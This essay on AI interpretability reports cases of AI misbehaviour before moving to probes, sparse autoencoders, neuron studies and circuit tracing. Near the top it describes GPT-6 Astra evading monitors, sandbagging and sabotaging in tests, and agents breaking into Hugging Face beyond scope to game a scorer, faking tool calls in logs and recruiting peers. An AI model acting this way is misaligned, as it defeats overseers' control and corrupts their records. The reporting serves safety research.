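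OpenAI's own tests in September 2026 gave grounds for this concern. The model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports control scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol.

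When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be possible mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing down its reasoning. If models can do harder tasks this way, they can also plan more without leaving a record.

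Most of the Astra findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but much of the evidence for this comes from the kinds of tests and monitors that a model with these capabilities might be able to fool. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

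### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

Investigators can still learn a great deal from written reasoning. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought.

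The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test's automated scorer worked, although the break-in alone might suggest that they were stealing the answers. METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags that counted as answers. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained by other means.

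OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had generated. Their behaviour makes sense only if we know that they wrongly expected a check. Investigators could find this expectation in the messages and chains of thought, but could not have worked it out from the break-in alone.

The chains of thought also show that the agents recognised the attack was not part of their task. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes one: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a simple desire for a high score would not explain. METR attributes the widespread participation partly to a general inclination to help other agents.

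This reconstruction may not be fully reliable, because at least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had faked, so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. The fakes METR noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more convincing ones. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought. METR suspects that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of those chains. If so, the evidence was good partly because of a choice that another developer might not make.

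The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have. The investigators could not run the research model that most of the agents used. METR and OpenAI had also agreed that the inquiry would not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

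METR could therefore explain fairly well what the agents were trying to do that week, but not what they were disposed to do in general. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they readily followed one another's requests. METR did not investigate this.

More access might answer such questions without any study of the model's internals. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to, among other things, run the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This inquiry was limited partly by access, so its limits do not show that behavioural evidence had been exhausted.

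### Evidence inside the model

In one sense, a model's internals hold evidence that its past behaviour does not, because the parameters and the input together determine the model's scores for the next token. Whatever would make the model misbehave in an untested situation must already be in its parameters. This evidence is useful, however, only if people can find and understand it.

Amodei compares questioning a model to detect deception with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but a terrorist has good reason to deny it. Training can likewise encourage a model to appear well behaved. Amodei regards interpretability as an independent check because developers do not normally train a model's activations to look innocent to an inspector.

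This independence can be lost if a developer trains the model until an interpretability tool stops finding signs of deception. The model might become honest, or it might come to represent deception in a way the tool cannot detect. Amodei therefore compares interpretability to a hidden exam, and advises developers to be very hesitant to train on its results and not to repeatedly adjust their training in response to them. For the same reason, chains of thought are less informative after a developer has trained them to look good.

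Amodei's practical evidence came from an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools, which suggests that the tools can help but not that they are necessary. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its models' alignment, gave a more urgent assessment in September 2026. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that audits were "starting to get really hard" and needed new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

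Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that interpretability could provide evidence that other methods miss. To conclude that safety requires interpretability, one must also show that no combination of other safeguards would be good enough. A developer might, for instance, limit what a model can reach, so that a harmful disposition could do little damage. The Hugging Face incident counts against relying on isolation alone, because the agents escaped, but stronger isolation might have held. The conclusion also assumes that interpretability can deliver what safety requires, which some interpretability researchers doubt. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering.

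### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers reject the demand for understanding. Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often know a treatment works long before they know why, and that their theories about why are often wrong. Requiring an AI system to be explainable could therefore harm patients if the explainable system were less accurate. He thinks it is more important to test carefully whether the system works for its intended purpose.

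A plausible explanation can lead doctors to prescribe a harmful treatment. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. In a large trial in the late 1980s, patients taking some of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but the theory that this would save lives was wrong.

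In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's results if it reliably produces correct ones, even if nobody can follow how. Evidence of reliability can come from checks that the software does what its designers specified, tests of whether its results hold up under changed conditions, its record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the subject. They add that a justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do, since treatment also depends on what the patient values.

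This works well for a program that looks for tumours in scans. The task is narrow, and doctors can often confirm the diagnosis later. A general-purpose agent is a harder case, because no specification lists everything it should refuse to do.

A track record of good conduct by earlier models is also poor evidence of how a new model will use abilities they lacked. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

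Developers nevertheless rely on such comparisons. Anthropic assesses the risk of misalignment in Mythos 5.2 partly by listing what has changed since its earlier models and asking whether its previous arguments still hold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this approach and broadly agrees with the result, but fears that it could lead developers to keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible, because each change looks too small to matter.

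An agent with evaluation awareness can recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so even a perfect record could be misleading. London's medical examples do not raise this problem, since a drug does not work differently because it is in a trial.

Defenders of reliability can reply that this calls for more realistic tests and closer monitoring, and that interpretability needs behavioural evidence too. If researchers claim that a pattern of activations means a model is lying, that is a theory about a mechanism, and it may be as wrong as the theory about irregular heartbeats. To test it, they have to check that the pattern appears when they already know the model is lying and is absent when they know it is not.

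## Finding concepts in a model's activations

A researcher who suspects that a pattern in a model's activations represents "this user wants help with a crime" can write it down as a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activation. She can find the direction by training a linear probe on labelled examples, or train a sparse autoencoder to find thousands of candidate directions without labels. She can also change the activations along a direction, which is called steering, and see what the model does.

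### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers run the model on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a direction w and a threshold that together separate the two groups. To classify a new prompt, they multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in w, add up the results, and compare the sum with the threshold.

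Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 0) and (1, 2). One way to fit the direction is to subtract the harmless average, (1, 1), from the harmful average, (3, 2), which gives w = (2, 1). The harmful prompts then score 7 and 9 and the harmless ones 2 and 4, so the threshold can go halfway between the two groups' average scores, at 5.5. A new prompt with the activation (2, 3) scores 7, so the probe flags it as harmful. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers usually fit w by logistic regression, which adjusts the direction and the threshold together to make the training labels as probable as possible.

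Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high score on new prompts shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses this information. A model's activations probably also contain information about whether the user writes "colour" or "color", and a probe could detect that even if the model gave the same answer either way. A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. If every harmful example is an instruction and many of the harmless ones are questions, a probe for harm may partly detect question marks.

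### Steering

Researchers can test whether a direction affects what the model does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at some layer while the model runs. The remaining layers then compute from the altered activations. In the example, adding (2, 1) to the harmless activation (1, 0) gives (3, 1), the activation of a harmful prompt. If the model now refuses a harmless request, its later layers must respond to something in that direction, because nothing else about the run has changed.

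Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, describes the best-known case. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and added it to the model's internal representation of every word. For 24 hours the public could talk to the resulting chatbot, which brought up the bridge whatever the question. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) points out that this tested for a causal link. Seeing the direction become active whenever the bridge came up would only have shown a correlation.

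Steering shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. Strong steering may also push activations well outside their usual range, where the model's reaction is weak evidence of how it normally works. To test whether the model relies on the direction, researchers need to ablate it, which means removing it from the activations of harmful prompts. If the model then stops refusing those prompts, it was probably using the direction. The label on a direction can still be wrong. A direction that makes a model refuse more often might represent danger, or it might just raise the probability of the word "sorry".

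Probes also require somebody to choose the concept in advance and collect examples of it. This limits their use for detecting dispositions that nobody intended, since a developer may not know what to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that splits each of a model's activations into a few parts, called features, in the hope that each one means something. Bricken and colleagues trained one on their one-layer language model after they had given up on making the model's neurons readable by design, and they found many interpretable features. In 2024 Anthropic did the same with one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and reported millions of them, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

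The autoencoder has two halves. For an activation x, the encoder computes a longer list f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of the decoder's grid W_d. The rebuilt activation x′ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus a fixed offset b_d. Researchers train both halves on activations from a large amount of text to make this loss as small as possible:

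loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is small if the autoencoder rebuilds the activation accurately. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is small if most latents are zero. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents at once, too many for a person to interpret.

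The triangle from the toy model of superposition, where three features share two neurons, can serve as an example. Suppose the features are French, legal language and computer code, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The autoencoder has one latent for each direction and no offsets, and λ is 0.2. Its encoder computes the same readings as the toy network, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

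| Text | Activation | Latents (French, legal, code) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| English contract | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| French contract | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The autoencoder works as intended on the recipe and the English contract. The English contract activates both neurons but only the legal latent. The French contract activates the right two latents at half strength, and the reconstruction is poor.

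Adding a fourth latent with its own direction, (0.5, 0.87), can reduce an autoencoder's loss on French contracts. If the encoder now doubles each reading and subtracts 1 before applying ReLU, only this latent activates on a French contract. The loss on French contracts falls from 0.45 to 0.2, and the loss on other texts stays the same. But the "French" latent no longer activates on French contracts, so anyone who relied on it to find French text would miss them all. Researchers call a similar fault in real autoencoders feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the cases the general one should cover.

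The penalty also makes training favour latent values that are slightly too low. On the recipe, for example, the loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.19 if the French latent had the value 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer designs avoid this by penalising the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values.

### Labelling the latents

The latents of a trained autoencoder are unlabeled. To label a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what those texts have in common. When there are tens of thousands of latents or more, researchers usually use a language model to do this.

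Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a common procedure for scoring how interpretable a latent is. A language model reads the texts that activate the latent most strongly, texts that activate it less, and random texts that do not activate it, then writes a description of the latent. It then reads new texts without their activations and uses the description to estimate how strongly each would activate the latent. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values.

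Averages of these scores can mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most latents each detect one particular pair of words, while a small group of unreadable latents alone reconstructs the activation. The average would be excellent because the easy latents far outnumber the rest, but anyone examining the latents active on an actual sentence would mostly see unreadable ones. They therefore recommend also weighting each latent by how often it is active. A good average also does not show that the model has learned anything, since researchers have obtained similar scores from transformers with random parameters.

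### Google DeepMind's test

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against, so in 2025 Smith and colleagues tried a practical test. If sparse autoencoders reveal the concepts a model uses, they should help with some task people already care about, and do at least roughly as well as simpler methods.

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open-weight model. The researchers expected autoencoders to have an advantage on out-of-distribution prompts, which are unlike those in the training set. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, including numbers that happen to correlate with harm only in the training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on such correlations.

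For training, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of requests for testing safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections, including one of innocent requests that models often refuse because the requests look toxic. The team then disguised some prompts by wrapping harmful requests in jailbreaks and by making harmful-looking text innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The test set had different disguises from the training set, such as two unseen jailbreaks and a request to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

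The researchers compared several probes on activations from layer 20:

| Probe | On familiar kinds of prompt | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear probe on the activations | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 0.999 |
| Single best latent | Much worse, could not fit the training set | Below the plain probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the plain probe |
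| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | 0.002 below the plain probe | 0.048 below the plain probe |

The plain probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. The probes built on latents fell furthest behind it on those prompts, where the team had expected them to do best. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Even then, the probe on rebuilt activations scored 0.039 below the plain probe on unfamiliar prompts. That probe could use everything the autoencoder preserved, so the autoencoder must have discarded some information about harmful intent.

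The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. Early on, one of the best latents for separating the two training sets responded to question marks, which distinguished the sets because only Alpaca contained questions. The team noticed this by reading the latent's label and cleaned the data, which also helped the plain probe. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to autoencoders, although the team thinks it could have found the problem by other means.

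They offer several explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. Or the model may have suitable concepts that the autoencoder missed or distorted. The latents may also have captured misleading patterns in the data and the genuine signal equally well. Better training might fix a distorted latent, but it would not help if harmful intent has no short description in terms of features.

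The Google DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders were somewhat useful but unlikely to be a "game-changer", and that the field had probably over-invested in them. It gave fundamental research on them a lower priority, though scaling them to larger models had earlier been one of its two main goals. It still valued them for exploring puzzling behaviour, where researchers do not know in advance which concept to probe for.

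One task on one model would be weak evidence for this, as the team acknowledges, but other comparisons had produced similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on a wide variety of datasets. Autoencoders at first seemed to help with finding misleading patterns, spotting poor data and classifying longer texts, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that found plain probes better than autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour, but also a study by Anthropic researchers that found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse related to biology.

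Sparse autoencoders have not clearly succeeded at steering either. AxBench is a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models with them. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who helped create it, notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders do worse on it than even simple baselines. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed a real effect, but it did not compare the method with a simpler one.

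### What a list of features leaves out

Smith and colleagues trained a probe for one concept and found that the reconstruction had lost relevant information, but usually nobody knows which concepts have been lost. Developers of autoencoders have mostly tried to reduce the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a commentary on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns that this error may be a poor guide to how well an autoencoder does on useful tasks. An autoencoder can drop a rare concept with almost no increase in its average error, even if a safety auditor needs that concept.

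Two autoencoders with the same design and training data can also learn partly different latents if they start from different random values. Labels tend to fit only a latent's strongest activations. A latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" may activate weakly on many other texts for no obvious reason. If the model uses those weak activations, the label is incomplete.

Researchers can treat these as engineering faults, and have fixed some of them. For example, in autoencoders that penalise the number of active latents, some latents respond to more than a tenth of all tokens and are often hard to interpret. The penalty depends only on average activity, so the loss is the same whether all latents are rarely active or a few are constantly active. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which largely eliminated the over-active latents and reduced accuracy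 only slightly.

Whether engineering can fix everything depends on how the model represents concepts. Many researchers accept that models represent at least some concepts as directions, and the success of linear probes supports this view. The strong feature hypothesis goes further and holds that a model's activations consist entirely of such features, so a complete list of them would describe everything the model represents. An autoencoder has a correct list to find only if this hypothesis is true. Smith and colleagues think current autoencoders are far from finding such a list, and are unsure whether one exists.

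The modular addition networks are a reason for doubt, because they place numbers on a circle, and a position on that circle takes two coordinates that mean little separately. An autoencoder could cover the circle with many latents, one for each short arc, but this would turn one simple shape into a long list of apparently unrelated concepts. Such a list can still be useful, since Smith and colleagues note that an approximate account of a model might be enough to tell whether it is faking good behaviour.

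### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had never needed autoencoders to untangle most neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier co-wrote some of the research that persuaded the field that neurons were tangled. He calls his essay "a working hypothesis".

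Cammarata begins with the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and car fronts in an early image model called InceptionV1. A LessWrong explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, argued that a neuron for some shared property would respond to other things with that property, and reported that neurons like this one responded only to cats and cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it. These responses are better evidence for the V shape than cats and cars alone, because "cats and cars" does not account for them. A revision on 30 October, reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarified that the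 neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

Cammarata calls his general explanation recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops during training, it branches out from its original meaning into related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Another neuron responded to "pr", to encoded strings in web addresses and to some Bengali text. These seemed unrelated until he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found words beginning with "pr".

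He also blames the design of InceptionV1 for its hard-to-interpret neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100% are when the architecture includes later improvements and the size and training data stay the same. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, they should have covered unrelated things.

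For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Neurons in such models can take large negative values as well as positive ones, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Under this method, a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles, each with one main function.

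These results differ sharply from earlier ones, partly because the measure changed. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains, the 2023 project counted a neuron only if a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in its activations, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons met that standard. A neuron with one main meaning can still fall short if its weaker activations follow no simple rule. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi likewise warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, though he considers the essay an important update.

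Cammarata says the percentages depend on how far one follows the weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. He describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he does not think it significantly changes the big picture. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

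### Tests of the neuron hypothesis

Part of this dispute is about words, and an experiment can avoid that part by testing whether a description of a neuron predicts anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. This mixture-of-experts model divides much of its MLP layers into groups of neurons called experts and uses only some of the experts for each token. The paper's five co-authors, including Cammarata, are all from Goodfire.

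The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts at each step. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so they concluded that weak activations matter little. Next, AI agents described individual neurons, and a language model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active. It distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a language model had estimated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

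The agents could also write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that is merely plausible. But telling an activating passage from random text is easy. A harder test would use near misses, such as a passage about Utah for a Colorado neuron. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts would barely affect it. Weak activations could therefore still matter for the kind of behaviour that a safety audit is looking for.

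Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single dominant role, but some are polysemantic, meaning they have several. *NeuronScope* (January 2026) had already treated the texts that activate a polysemantic neuron as a mixture of groups and aimed to explain each group separately, which may fit these neurons better than a single label.

The pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked whether the sparsity result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even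 if each neuron were easy to read, there would be many more of them to read at once.

Support also came from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output, not only at what activates them. An active neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed list of numbers to the model's running total, so it works rather like a small, built-in steering vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it added "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

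*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that readable neurons selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on such examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. So when developers can name a concept and give examples of it, a plain probe is still hard to beat at detecting it, as it was in Google DeepMind's test.

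A map of readable neurons would be more valuable for unknown dangers, and Cammarata expects it to get easier to fill in, since each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center has a much lower figure, putting the share of what happens inside leading models that researchers understand at under 0.01%. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because labelling a neuron does not explain what the model computes with it. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

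## Tracing computations and putting activations into words

To explain how a model reached a particular answer, researchers need to know which features activated which others, and which changed the output. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic have published methods for tracing those causes, for translating activations into ordinary sentences, and for listing the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic's closed Claude models, but outsiders can try all three methods on open-weight models. For example, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for the tracing method, with the caution that the method reveals a model's steps only "partially".

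### A replacement model and its graph

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits by building a more readable substitute for a model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The substitute, called a transcoder, resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input, so it imitates a step of the computation.

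Ameisen and colleagues call the transcoder's units features. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(Wₑ(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

y′(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

x(ℓ) is the model's list of numbers for a token at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the values of the features that read from that layer, and y′(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings y′ close to the real output while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

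Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers tested only prompts that the original got right without being very confident, which made the test harder than average. Even so, the gap is large, because errors compound from layer to layer.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement. They run the original model, record the attention weights between tokens and the transcoder's error at each layer, and put both into the replacement as fixed values. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the correction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

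When attention is held fixed, the effects of features on one another add up. If a feature has the value 2 and its connection to a later feature has the weight 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the later feature's input. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

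### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One group studying arithmetic in language models had found a version of the Clock algorithm, while another had found a collection of memorised rules. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found several rough calculations running in parallel.

One path deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which favours answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of them arrives at roughly 92. The model answers 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

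The combination feature is there because no feature can recognise a sum in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature had to be active only when two numbers add up to 5, as in 1+4 and 2+3. Together, those two problems have the same inputs as 1+3 and 2+4, with 1 and 2 in first place and 3 and 4 in second. If 1+4 and 2+3 both pass the threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must pass it too, so the feature will also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations.

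The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected features in the original model. When they reversed the feature for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened but the estimate of about 92 remained. The model confidently answered 98, which was roughly the right size but had the wrong last digit, consistent with the graph. Reversing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

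Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 in 98 would fit the model adding the remaining digit to itself (9+9=18), but reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, where that explanation predicts 92. The researchers consider their findings broadly in line with the memorised rules. They also see some of the features as more and less precise versions of the Clock, so the two accounts may describe the same computation in different terms.

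The 18-layer model showed a similar pattern when recalling a fact. It completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another starts from Jordan's name and favours basketball over football. Suppressing either path made the answer much less likely but had a smaller effect on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

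### What a graph leaves out

The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace what caused them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and 39% came from errors.

A graph also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. The 18-layer model correctly completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but in the graph the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention, which their method does not explain.

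The transcoder may also take shortcuts that the original model does not. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforced each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. Its graph is much easier to read, but if the original model contains the chain, it misrepresents the mechanism.

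Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in two ways. First, they compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Second, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. The differences grew with every layer, so a graph is better evidence about neighbouring features than about long chains of features.

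Reading a graph takes a lot of work because, even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers generally found human labels for the features more reliable than automatic ones, and grouped related features by hand because no automatic method was good enough. Knowledge Atlas, in second-hand notes on the research, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight, and recommends the method for exploration, not for analysing prompts in bulk. The published examples are therefore probably clearer than most. Ameisen and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Haiku for the addition example partly because its patterns were clearer than the smaller model's.

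### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder avoids most of this labour by producing sentences that a person can read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt in which an activation replaces one token, and writes a few short passages about that activation. The reconstructor, a copy of the same model cut off at the layer under study, predicts the original activation from this text alone.

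If h is the activation, z the verbaliser's text and R(z) the reconstructor's attempt, training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average regardless of the text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

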